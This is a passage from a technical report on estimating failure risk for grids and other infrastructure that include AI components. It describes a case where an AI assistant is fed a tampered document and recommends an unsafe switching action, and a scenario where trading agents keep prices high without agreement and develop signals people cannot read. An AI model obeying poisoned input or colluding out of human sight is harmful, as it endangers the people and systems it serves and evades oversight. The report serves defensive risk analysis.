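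An analyst can combine this model with a fault tree, using the tree to estimate the probability of the initial failure and the branching model to estimate how many failures follow. Suppose a wrong instruction in the control room, which has an estimated probability of 0.07% a month, always trips one line. If λ is 0.5, the chance that at least ten lines trip is about 1 in 100,000 per month. If λ is 0.9, it is about 1 in 7,700, even though the control room is just as reliable.

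### Estimating λ from outage records

Ren and Dobson estimated λ from the times at which lines tripped. They assigned outages more than an hour apart to separate cascades, because operators have usually finished responding by then. Within a cascade, they assigned outages more than a minute apart to separate stages, because automatic protection acts within a minute. Their estimate of λ was the number of outages after the first stage divided by the total number of outages.

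The data covered nine years in a network of about 200 lines. Of the 396 outages, 100 came after the first stage, so λ was about 0.25. A single year of data would have given an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.14, too large to distinguish 0.25 from 0.4. The estimate excludes about 260 outages that occurred over two days, possibly the network's worst episode, because the records did not give their times.

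Ren and Dobson stress that an earlier outage in the model didn't necessarily cause the later ones. If a storm knocks out two lines ten minutes apart, the calculation counts the second outage as spread from the first. A λ estimated this way therefore combines spread with shared causes. Operators can use it to predict how many lines will be lost, but not to decide which of the two problems to fix.

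*Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events* (Dobson and Carreras, 2010) used a larger set of 8,864 outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. The overall λ was 0.29, but λ increased as cascades progressed. Each initial outage led to an average of 0.18 outages in the next stage, and this average rose to 0.38, 0.52 and 0.68 in the following stages before levelling off at roughly 0.75.

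The overall λ is dominated by the many small cascades that stop early, so it underestimates the number of outages in long ones. Nine stages after the initial outages, the data contained 32 outages, whereas a constant λ of 0.29 would predict about 0.1. By the formula above, an outage at the start of a cascade would lead to a total of 1.4 outages if λ stayed at 0.29, but an outage late in a long cascade leads to a total of about four. Dobson and Carreras found that reducing the spread at a single early stage prevents more large cascades than reducing it at a single later stage.

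*Finding a Zipf distribution and cascading propagation metric* (Dobson, 2018) found the same acceleration in the number of stages in 6,687 cascades over 14 years. The fitted curve implies that 17% of cascades continue beyond the first stage. Of those that reach a second stage, 38% continue, and of those that reach a tenth, about 80% do. The chance that a cascade lasts at least ten stages was 0.5% overall but 3.7% during storms. A year-round average would therefore understate the chance of such a long cascade during a storm by a factor of about seven.

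These chances come from the fitted curve, because the longest cascades are too rare to count reliably. Dobson calculates that 1,000 cascades are enough to estimate the chance of a large one to within a factor of 1.5. This utility had about 480 cascades a year, so it would need about two years of data. (Dobson's figure of 1.3 years appears to divide by the yearly number of outages instead of cascades.)

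Most disturbances stop almost at once. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (Dobson, Maldonado and Anitescu, 2024) examined which connected lines tripped within the same minute in two American grids. In both, 93% of events involved a single line, and only 1% to 2% involved three or more. However, large events were more common than they would be if the probability fell exponentially with size. In the fitted curve, doubling the number of lines reduced the probability to about 6% of its previous value.

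All these studies used real outages, so their data include interactions that no analyst had listed in advance. This is an advantage over a fault tree. But the studies did not separate outages that involved AI from the rest, and they cannot show whether adding AI to a grid would change λ.

### Networks that depend on each other

A power grid needs a communications network to control it, and the communications network needs power. A separate λ for each network would miss the failures that pass between them. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) extends the branching model to several kinds of failure by replacing λ with a table of averages, one for the effect of each kind on every other. The table's largest eigenvalue measures how fast failures grow or die out overall, as λ does in the model with one kind of failure.

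For example, suppose each power failure causes an average of 0.4 further power failures and 0.3 communications failures, and each communications failure causes an average of 0.4 further communications failures and 0.3 power failures. An engineer who studied either network alone would calculate a λ of 0.4 and expect a total of 1.7 failures for each initial one, including the initial failure. For the two networks together, λ is 0.7 and the expected total is 3.3. If each failure caused an average of 0.5 failures in the other network instead of 0.3, λ would be 0.9 and the expected total would be 10, but the engineer's estimate for either network alone would still be 1.7.

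The 2014 paper applied its method to simulated cascades on a standard test grid. It linked three outcomes: line outages, customers losing power and parts of the grid becoming isolated. Including these links brought the simulated grid closer to the point at which failures sustain themselves. The links were between different effects within one grid, not between two separate networks.

A fault can also spread before anything has failed outright. *Incremental Risk Assessment for Cascading Failures in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Systems* (Liu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for a group of agents that try to agree on a meeting time by exchanging messages with a delay. When one agent drifts far from the others, the risk that another will do so changes by an amount that depends on the network, the delay and the random disturbances. By the paper's formula, a delay of about two-thirds of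 the longest that the group can tolerate more than triples the variance of the group's most delay-sensitive pattern of disagreement. These results come from formulas and simulations of an idealised group, not from infrastructure, but they are a reason to test AI agents with realistic communication delays.

### AI agents in connected infrastructure

In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) warn that a group of AI agents can produce harmful results even if each agent behaves as intended, and that errors can spread between the agents and the hardware, data and models beneath them. They give no failure rates. In *Risk and Reliability Evaluation of Future Industrial Automation Systems*, Morozov, Fabarisov and Vock (2026) reviewed 95 papers on industrial risk analysis and concluded that it is unclear whether existing methods can capture complex failures in AI-driven systems.

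*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a scenario for a future electricity grid in which AI agents manage household devices, combine the output of many homes, trade electricity and help run national and cross-border networks. In one part, a favourable forecast for renewable energy leads several trading agents to buy. The price rises, other agents buy because it is rising, and news of the increase attracts still more buyers until the price collapses. Each agent follows its own strategy correctly, and the instability comes from the feedback between them.

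The scenario also includes agents that learn to keep prices high without an explicit agreement, mixtures of trading strategies that make prices chaotic, and agents that develop signals people cannot interpret. In the last case, an attacker exploits the signals, cooperation between the agents breaks down, and the disturbance spreads into the physical grid.

Darius and colleagues give no probability for any of these outcomes. They cite other research to support individual steps in the scenario, including simulations of price-setting by electric-vehicle charging companies and evidence of herding in energy markets. The link from unstable prices to a blackout is the weakest part of the argument, because grid operators have ways to balance supply and demand that don't depend on traders behaving sensibly. The scenario is most useful as a source of interactions to test in simulation.

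In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 226 sources on AI and the security of critical infrastructure. By their count, only 23 dealt with how failures spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence. They warn that these counts measure how much has been published, not how often incidents occur. They describe the evidence on spread as sparse and do not estimate the probability that a failure will spread.

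Thapa and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. An operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same false information, which delays the recovery. A fault tree could include the bad recommendation and the operator's mistake, but the effect on the other tools would be harder to include because the analyst would have to know which of them read the same document. Thapa and colleagues also point out that if several operators use the same AI model, one compromise could reach all of them at once. This is a common-cause failure across organisations, and a single utility's fault tree would not show it.

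*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) divides a system into seven layers, including sensors, data, computing and timing, and traces how a fault passes from one layer to another. It then uses a Markov model to calculate the chance that the fault ends in catastrophe within a set time. In the example of a warehouse robot, corrupted sensor data lead to a late decision and an unsafe movement, and the chance of catastrophe within 0.75 seconds is 50.6%. For a bank's AI agent that processes loan documents, the chance is 22.3%.

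These figures are simulated from values that experts assigned. The researchers simulated each case 5,000 times, which shows how uncertainty in the assigned values affects the result but does not test whether those values are correct. The probabilities apply only once a fault has entered the system, so they do not estimate how often robots or bank agents fail. Karim and colleagues say that they are demonstrating a method, not providing a universal calibration, and that measured values should replace the experts' figures.

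The method is better suited to comparing safeguards. In the robot example, the safeguards reduce the chance of catastrophe by a factor of 1.527, from about 77% to 50.6%. An engineer could compare this with the effect of a faster emergency stop. But the comparison could still be wrong if the assigned values favour one safeguard over another.

### Accidents without a failed component

The sociologist Charles Perrow made the general argument against relying on component probabilities in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. He argued that some systems are both complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can understand it. He called serious accidents in such systems normal because the design makes them inevitable, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each device also adds interactions.

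The outage records support part of this argument, since cascades do accelerate and include combinations of failures that no one planned for. But the records also show that protection systems stop most disturbances at a single line, so safety devices in a tightly coupled system can work well most of the time. Perrow's argument also doesn't include an estimate of how often accidents will happen. An operator who accepts that they are inevitable still needs to know whether to expect one every ten years or every ten thousand years.

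Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and co-author of the 1986 experiment on independently written software, turned a similar argument into a method that treats safety as a problem of control instead of component reliability. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that the sensors most likely produced a false signal when the landing legs unfolded, and that the software treated this signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The sensors and the software both behaved as their designers expected, but nobody had designed them to work safely together.

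Her method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from the losses that the operator wants to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. In the control room, the loss is a blackout, the hazard is an overloaded line, and the action is a transfer of power to line C:

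| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | Line A stays overloaded because no function orders a transfer |
| Someone takes it when it is unsafe | A function orders a transfer when line C is already full |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | A second transfer begins before the measurements include the first |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Power continues to flow to line C after its spare capacity is gone |

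Finally, the analyst looks for reasons each unsafe action might occur. In the third row, the checkers rely on measurements that are a few seconds old. The operator can remove the hazard by making the checkers reserve capacity for each transfer when they approve it, before the measurements change. The analysis found this problem, which the fault tree had missed, without using any failure probabilities.

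STPA doesn't rank hazards by likelihood. Karim and colleagues criticize such methods for identifying hazards without estimating the remaining risk. An analysis of a real control room might identify hundreds of unsafe actions, and an operator with a limited budget would not know which to address first. A regulator also couldn't compare the result with a limit on acceptable risk. Leveson replies that probabilities for software and human decisions are often guesses, and that engineers should instead remove or control hazards according to their severity. This argument is persuasive when the remedy is as cheap as reserving capacity, but less so when it would mean building another power line.

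The two approaches can be combined, because the operator may be able to measure the rate of a hazard that STPA finds. Suppose the measurements refresh every four seconds, and each of the two functions orders a transfer to line C 100 times a month at random moments. A month has about 650,000 four-second intervals, so on average both functions would issue orders in the same interval about 0.015 times a month (100 × 100 / 650,000). If every such coincidence overloads the line, the chance of an overload is about 1.5% a month, more than 20 times the fault tree's estimate of 0.07% for a wrong instruction. The real rate could be higher, since both functions may react to the same heatwave, but the operator could find it by counting coincidences in the control room's logs.

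## Risk estimates compared with operating records

Analysts can check one number in a risk estimate by counting events in a control room's logs. To check the whole estimate, they have to compare it with years of operation, and it must have been published before the accidents happened. The best-known comparisons are for nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle.

### Core melts predicted and observed

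In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission put the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at around one in a million per reactor per year. Wellock reports that this figure came from a poll of experts, and that the commission admitted nobody would ever know the exact value. The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen, later calculated a probability of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year for a core melt, which is a broader class of accident. For the 100 or so American reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expected by 1980, this meant about a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year. The study's charts gave an uncertainty of a factor of five in either direction for the probabilities of nuclear accidents. If the same factor applied to core melts, the true probability per reactor per year would lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 4,000.

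Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the commission set up a seven-person review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the estimate's uncertainty. Lewis said in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that he thought Rasmussen agreed.

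The reviewers found several faults that could make the estimate too low. Rasmussen's team had treated common-cause failures inadequately, and the reviewers doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team had concluded. Other faults could make the estimate too high. The team had given operators no credit for improvising during an accident, as the staff of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama did during a fire in 1975, and had often chosen cautious values for uncertain quantities. The reviewers endorsed fault trees and event trees for comparing accident sequences, but generally advised against using them to estimate absolute probabilities without adequate data. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit implied by operating experience.

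The commission accepted the criticism in January 1979 and told its staff to use PRA cautiously. In March a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, cooling water escaped, and operators who misunderstood the leak cut back the emergency cooling. The accident destroyed the reactor. It also renewed interest in the study, according to a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and operator error as significant contributors to the risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained six months before the accident that the commission's research and regulation neglected both.

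*Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) attributes the meltdown mainly to inadequate diagnostic equipment in the control room. Rasmussen's team had left this out when estimating the chance that emergency cooling water would fail to reach the core. Poor instruments can lead several operators to make the same error, because they mislead everyone who reads them.

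Benjamin and colleagues compared the estimate with the worldwide record up to 2012. They counted three core-melt accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011) in about 15,000 reactor-years. The result depends on what one counts:

| Events counted | Rate per reactor-year | Compared with 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All three accidents | 1 in 5,000 | 4 times as high |
| Each melted reactor, with three at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 6.7 times |
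| The two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 10 times |
| Fukushima only, as the one accident from a known risk | 1 in 15,000 | 1.3 times |

Benjamin and colleagues count Fukushima once because one initiating event led to all its meltdowns. However, the 1975 estimate was for a single reactor, and a company with several reactors on one coast needs to know that a tsunami can disable them together. The close match in the last row shows that the analysts were roughly right about the accidents they had considered. It does little to vindicate the estimate, because people living near a reactor are also exposed to accidents the analysts had not considered.

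Three accidents are too few to determine the rate precisely. The 95% interval runs from about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700, which includes the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000. If that estimate were correct, there would be a 4% chance of three or more accidents in 15,000 reactor-years. The record therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the estimate was too low. The tenfold figure deserves less weight because it comes from a count that ends soon after the second accident. If the rate had never changed, there would still be an 18% chance that at least two of the three accidents fell within the first 4,000 reactor-years.

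The comparison also includes reactors that Rasmussen's team did not study, such as Chernobyl, which had a Soviet design. The team analysed only the two types of water-cooled reactor that American utilities were using. Leaving out Chernobyl would be fair only if one also left out the operating years of every other design the team did not study. For 100 American reactors, the team's estimate implies an 18% chance of at least one core melt in 40 years, so Three Mile Island alone does not contradict it.

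Some defenders of the study claimed that it had overstated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the average was most likely 12 times too high, and at worst a little less than four times too low. If the true rate were 1 in 240,000, the chance of three accidents in 15,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 26,000. *WASH-1400* (1981), a comparison of the study with operating experience, also concluded that the core-melt figure could not be an underestimate. In 1981 engineers had not yet established that much of the core at Three Mile Island had melted, so the number of past core melts was uncertain. Science Applications accepted that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13, and this criticism of the study has held up best.

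### The Space Shuttle

Estimates of the Space Shuttle's failure probability differed so widely that even a short operating record could rule some of them out. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of the Shuttle Challenger in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he reported that working engineers put the chance of losing the vehicle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

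Benjamin and colleagues collected other estimates from before and after the accident:

| Date | Basis | Chance of loss per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | Greater use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis similar to the 1995 PRA | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full PRAs | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |

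NASA lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights, so the observed loss rate was 1 in 68. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers had been right, and 39% if the engineers had been. The record isn't precise enough to settle smaller disagreements. The 95% interval for the loss rate runs from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19, which includes both the 1983 and 1998 estimates, although they differ by a factor of almost seven.

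*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest PRA and 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk at important points in the programme. Orr (2015) quotes the result for the first flight, a 1 in 12 chance of losing the crew and vehicle. The model also included flight software, and gave a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would cause a catastrophic failure during ascent and the ejection seats would fail to save the crew.

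Hamlin found that the risk fell unevenly with experience. It barely changed during the first 25 flights, because engineers had not addressed its main causes, and the redesign after Challenger then cut it by about 40%. In the late 1990s the risk rose by about 80%, because more debris began to hit the spacecraft after NASA stopped using Freon to apply the insulating foam on the fuel tank. NASA had made that change to comply with a government directive. Changes after the Columbia accident then lowered the risk by about 35%.

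Hamlin's figures are also estimates. The first 24 flights all succeeded, which had only a 12% chance of happening if the risk was 1 in 12 per flight. NASA may have been lucky, or the model may overstate the early risk because the analysts already knew what had failed.

Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the Challenger and Columbia accidents from the model to see what a detailed probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) would have predicted. Before Challenger's last flight, the risk recalculated with those lessons was about five times that prediction. Engineers had known before the accidents that cold could make the O-rings (rubber seals in the booster rockets) fail and that foam could damage the spacecraft. An analyst could have included both failure paths in a fault tree and still underestimated the total risk by giving them probabilities that were too low.

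### Margins for unknown risks

Rockets fail often enough to show how risk changes as engineers gain experience. Benjamin and colleagues report that launch systems that entered service between 1957 and 1998 failed on 28% of their first five launches, but only 7% of all launches up to 1999. For the vehicles they examined in detail, the chance of loss typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each cause of failure that appeared.

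Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin to the calculated risk of a new system. For a familiar design developed under little time pressure, the margin is about equal to the calculated risk. It rises to about four times the calculated risk when the technology is new, time pressure is significant, and managers give cost or schedule at least as much priority as safety. In extreme cases, it is nine times the calculated risk. For the invented control room, these margins would raise the estimate from 0.07% a month to 0.14%, 0.35% or 0.7%.

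Adding such a margin is better than assuming that the list of failures is complete, but the multipliers are rough. Most of the data come from spaceflight, and Benjamin and colleagues chose programmes with a history of accidents or near misses, so the margins are probably larger than a typical programme would need. An AI system could still need a larger margin, since a weakness shared by all 23 components in the control room raised the estimate 70-fold.

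They would remove the margin only after at least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with evidence that the risk had levelled off. If one month in the control room counts as one use, 125 uses would take more than ten years. A supplier is likely to replace the model long before then.

### Learning from near misses

Analysts can correct an estimate without waiting for an accident by studying precursors, which are events that could have led to one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists an Accident Sequence Precursor programme among its activities in *Operating Reactors Sub-Arena*. *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, from the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, explains the calculation used in this kind of analysis. If inspectors find that an emergency pump had been out of order for six months, analysts set its chance of working to zero in the plant's risk model and calculate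 how much the risk of core damage rose.

Suppose an audit of the control room shows that a configuration error made one of the three checkers approve every instruction for a month. During that month, the vote failed if either of the other two checkers missed an error, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. The top event then had a probability of 0.0954 × 0.0975, or 0.93%, about 13 times the usual figure. Even if the configuration error did no harm, the operator can learn from it that one such month each year would double the average monthly probability from 0.07% to 0.14%.

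Warnings of this kind preceded both Three Mile Island and Challenger. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling, as those at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. The Davis-Besse reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in time.

Before the Challenger accident, NASA had repeatedly seen erosion of the O-rings. According to Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*, Feynman thought officials had fooled themselves by treating the erosion as a sign of resilience. He compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*, he describes the accident as the last in a sequence with "warning after warning after warning".

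A manager who counted only losses would have lowered the estimated risk after each flight with an eroded seal, while a precursor analyst would have raised it, treating the erosion as a partial failure. Even the manager's method gave little reason for confidence, because after 24 flights without a loss, the 95% upper limit on the probability of loss was still 12% per flight.

Precursor analysis still depends on the completeness of the risk model. Analysts can easily recalculate the risk for a broken pump that is already in the fault tree, but if a near miss follows a path nobody had listed, they first have to add a branch. Staff also have to notice the near miss. If one of three checkers approves a wrong instruction and the other two block it, the grid suffers no damage, and staff can find the error only if someone keeps and reads the individual votes.

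### One faulty update and a cluster of outages

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. This was less than 1% of all Windows computers, but the crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters on the same day.

Engineers could establish the common cause because they had evidence beyond the timing of the crashes. The affected computers all ran the same security software and had received the same file. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, and computers that were offline for all of those minutes did not crash, nor did those running Mac or Linux systems. The company also found that its software had crashed Windows by trying to read 21 values when it had received only 20. Deleting the file let the computers start normally again.

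There is no comparable evidence for a cluster of outages in November 2026. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, a report for the Associated Press, describe seven outages within a week:

| Date | Organisation | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
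| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A failure in its own system |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | A technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency | A failure during scheduled maintenance |

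The US government said there was no indication that the outages were linked, and the companies said they had no evidence of a link. Several of the explanations are too vague to rule out a shared component. But nobody has identified a product that all seven had in common, or shown that similar organisations without it kept working.

Whether seven outages in one week could be due to chance depends on how often such outages normally occur. If newsworthy outages happened independently and averaged two a week, seven or more would occur in about 0.5% of weeks, and the chance of at least one such week in a year would be 21%. If they averaged one a week, that chance would be 0.4%. Calculating the actual chance would require a consistent count of outages over several years. News reports are a poor substitute, because journalists are more likely to cover small outages after a large one. Marriott's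 sign-in problems might have received little coverage in a quieter week.

Some of the outages may have had a weaker kind of shared cause. AI tools have been finding security flaws in widely used software, and organisations are rushing to install patches. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the National Security Agency's outage to patches that followed an October alert about the programming language PHP. An urgent patch can cause failures in many organisations, much as a storm can cause separate faults across a grid. This does not explain all seven outages, because Microsoft had begun installing its defective network fix over the summer, before the PHP alert. An investigator could test the explanation by comparing outage rates between organisations that rushed to patch and similar ones that waited.

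### Records of AI failures in infrastructure

Microsoft said that AI and agents did not cause its outage, and Grantham-Philips and colleagues do not attribute any of the others to an AI component. The November outages therefore add nothing to the count of AI failures in infrastructure, for which there is little public data. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) name the lack of historical data as one source of uncertainty about the effects of advanced AI.

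Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on press reports. They include a failure only if someone noticed it, connected it to AI and made it public, and they do not count how often AI components worked correctly. The rocket records are much more useful because they include successes. They list 390 failures in 4,378 launches between 1957 and 1999, and estimating the failure rate requires both numbers.

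Suppose the press reports three wrong switching recommendations from AI tools at utilities in one year. The failure rate was 1 in 1,000 if the tools made 3,000 recommendations that year, but 1 in a million if they made 3 million. If a count showed 120,000 recommendations, the estimated rate would be 1 in 40,000, with a 95% interval from about 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 14,000.

Even this interval is valid only if staff recognised every error. If they noticed only one in ten, the true rate would be ten times the recorded rate. Utilities could look for missed errors by asking engineers to review a random sample of the recommendations that nobody had questioned, but this would take a lot of work. Even if the engineers found no errors in a sample of 3,000, the error rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, which is 40 times the recorded rate.

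## What infrastructure regulators ask for when no failure probability can be given

A regulator may have to decide whether an operator can install an AI component when neither tests nor operating records have produced a credible failure rate. The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States (CNSC, ONR and NRC) wrote in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They concluded that it is difficult to trust such a component to perform any function reliably.

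The statement is too strong if taken literally, because failure-free tests put an upper limit on the failure rate of a fixed model under a known mix of inputs. The regulators object that most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give significant assurance, and that earlier results can quickly become obsolete if a model changes in service. Their paper outlines what an operator could offer instead of a failure probability, but it sets no requirements and is not formal guidance.

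### Taking reliability from the architecture

The regulators suggest that the claim of reliability may have to come from the architecture, meaning how the AI component connects to the rest of the system. Conventional equipment can limit the inputs the AI component receives and the outputs it can send. If every output within the limits is safe, even an unexpected AI failure may do no harm. The operator can also place the simplest possible technology beside the AI component, because engineers can analyse how a simple device fails.

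Suppose the AI functions in the invented control room issue 200 instructions a month in total, and a simple electronic limiter replaces the three AI checkers. The limiter compares each instruction with the measured load and capacity of every line and blocks any that would cause an overload. The grid carries out a wrong instruction only if a function issues one and the limiter fails to block it, so an AND gate joins the two events.

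The limiter's required reliability depends on what the operator can show about the AI functions. To keep the top event at the original estimate of 0.07% a month, the limiter would need to meet these targets:

| Share of AI instructions that may be wrong | Wrong instructions a month | Highest acceptable failure probability of the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (nothing known) | 200 | 1 in 286,000 |
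| 10% | 20 | 1 in 28,600 |
| 1% | 2 | 1 in 2,860 |

The operator now mainly has to show that the limiter works. This helps because engineers can inspect a simple device's logic as well as test it. The AI functions' error rate still matters because it determines how often the limiter has to act, and even a crude upper bound on that rate greatly reduces the testing the limiter needs. If the operator knows nothing about the AI functions, supporting the limiter's target by testing alone would take about 856,000 failure-free tests. If 299 failure-free tests of the AI functions show that at most 1% of their instructions are wrong, the limiter needs only about 8,600.

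CNSC, ONR and NRC give an example of an AI system that increases the demands on a reactor's safety systems without controlling any safety equipment. It analyses maintenance data for the reactor's turbine and recommends less maintenance. The turbine then shuts down unexpectedly more often, which shuts down the reactor and puts more demands on its safety systems. An analyst who looked only at the AI system's direct connections would miss this effect.

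### When containment fails

Protection has to act before the damage is done. Engineers can check an AI's output before using it to design or maintain a safety system, but there may be no time to check when AI adjusts a control system in real time. Suppose two wrong instructions a month reach the limiter, and 1 in 100 of them takes effect too quickly for the limiter to respond. The probability of the top event is then about 2% a month, 30 times the target, even if the limiter meets its own target on all other instructions.

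The limiter also has to be independent of whatever misled the AI. If both rely on a faulty sensor that shows spare capacity on a full line, an AI function may order a transfer to that line and the limiter will allow it. The sensor fault then causes the top event by itself, so it is a minimal cut set with one member. If it has a probability of 0.3% a month, the top event's probability rises from 0.07% to about 0.37%. Giving the limiter a separate sensor would reduce that probability much more than improving the limiter itself.

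Containment works best when there is a safe state to fall back on. A reactor's protection system can shut the reactor down, although the fuel still needs cooling. Shutting down a whole grid, however, causes the blackout that the protection was supposed to prevent. The limiter can block a harmful transfer but can't order one that an overloaded line needs. In a fault tree with a blackout as the top event, "no function orders a necessary transfer" would enter through an OR gate without any protection also having to fail, so the unknown AI failure rate would directly affect the result.

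The regulators acknowledge that conventional technology cannot prevent the consequences of AI failure in some uses. They also say that failure in certain applications may have such severe consequences that using AI there would be very hard to justify.

### AI-modulated systems

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) commissioned further work from the safety consultancy Adelard. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (Adelard, 2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, whether engineers count failures per demand or per year. This conclusion is based on arguments about how developers specify, build and test AI, not on measured failure rates, so it does not show how large the difference is.

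Adelard therefore assesses the "AI-modulated system", which includes the people, data, training process and equipment around the AI component. It avoids the more common term "AI-enabled" because that presupposes a benefit.

Each basic event in a fault tree needs a definition of failure, but the consultancy argues that operators often choose AI for tasks where nobody can specify the right output for every input. An AI planner might begin a good plan with a step so unusual that it looks like a fault. Two analysts could read the same log, disagree about which steps were failures, and calculate different failure rates.

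According to Adelard, an operator can justify an AI component by arguing that the system can tolerate any AI failure, that other components can prevent a failure from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds.

To show that a system tolerates failure, the operator has to show that it stays safe whatever the AI component outputs. The operator can limit the effect of those outputs with ordinary software that caps a value, or with a valve that physically cannot open beyond a certain point. If the AI controls several values, every permitted combination also has to be safe, because outputs that are safe separately can be unsafe together, as when the two transfers overloaded line C. Adelard points out that a random number generator behind the same limits would be just as safe, so the operator needs separate evidence that the AI is good enough to be worth using.

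If some outputs could cause harm, the operator needs monitors:

- Environment monitors check that conditions remain within the range for which engineers designed the AI. This is easy for a temperature but hard for the contents of an image. Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that tries to recognise unfamiliar inputs.
- Health monitors look for signs of trouble inside the AI component, such as a low confidence score. These scores are not probabilities, so an analyst should not turn "97% confident" into a 3% chance of failure in a fault tree.
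- Behaviour monitors keep the outputs within limits known to be safe. Tighter limits are easier to enforce, but they also remove more of the benefit of using AI.

Detecting a problem is useful only if something else can take over. Adelard considers a conventional backup unlikely, because an operator with an adequate one would probably not need the AI. Control therefore usually passes to a person, who has to notice the problem and bring the system to a safe state in time, perhaps after months in which the AI made no visible mistakes. Adelard warns that organisations often include a person mainly as a "liability sink", someone to hold responsible when the AI goes wrong.

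Monitoring is much easier when checking an answer takes less effort than finding one. If AI proposes a thousand designs for a component and conventional software can reliably identify a good one, it hardly matters if the others are bad. A utility could use AI to search for network layouts this way, provided that its conventional simulation covers the relevant conditions.

The argument that AI removes more risk than it adds is the hardest to make without numbers. British operators must reduce risks to "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). CNSC, ONR and NRC give the example of AI that handles hazardous material in a sealed glove box, where the risk of damage to the containment may be negligible compared with the radiation dose that workers avoid. That comparison is easy because the difference is so large. When the benefit and the added risk are closer, an operator needs at least rough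 estimates of both to show which is greater.

### Finding failures before estimating them

Adelard's proposed risk assessment concentrates on finding failures. Analysts decide what belongs to the system, then model it from several viewpoints, including its architecture, supply chain, human tasks and control relationships (as in STPA). They go through each model using prompts such as "more", "less" or "other" and a list of known AI problems, such as invented facts and changes in the input data over time. Finally, they decide which risks to accept and when to repeat the analysis.

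The different viewpoints and prompts should help analysts think of failure paths they would otherwise omit. But the method doesn't assign a probability to each problem. The list of AI problems is also incomplete, and Adelard recommends research to extend it.

Developers can train copies of an AI component on different data, or with the data in a different order, to reduce the faults the copies share. Adelard warns that the effect is unpredictable and that developers would have to test every version again. These changes also would not supply a requirement that is missing from all the copies.

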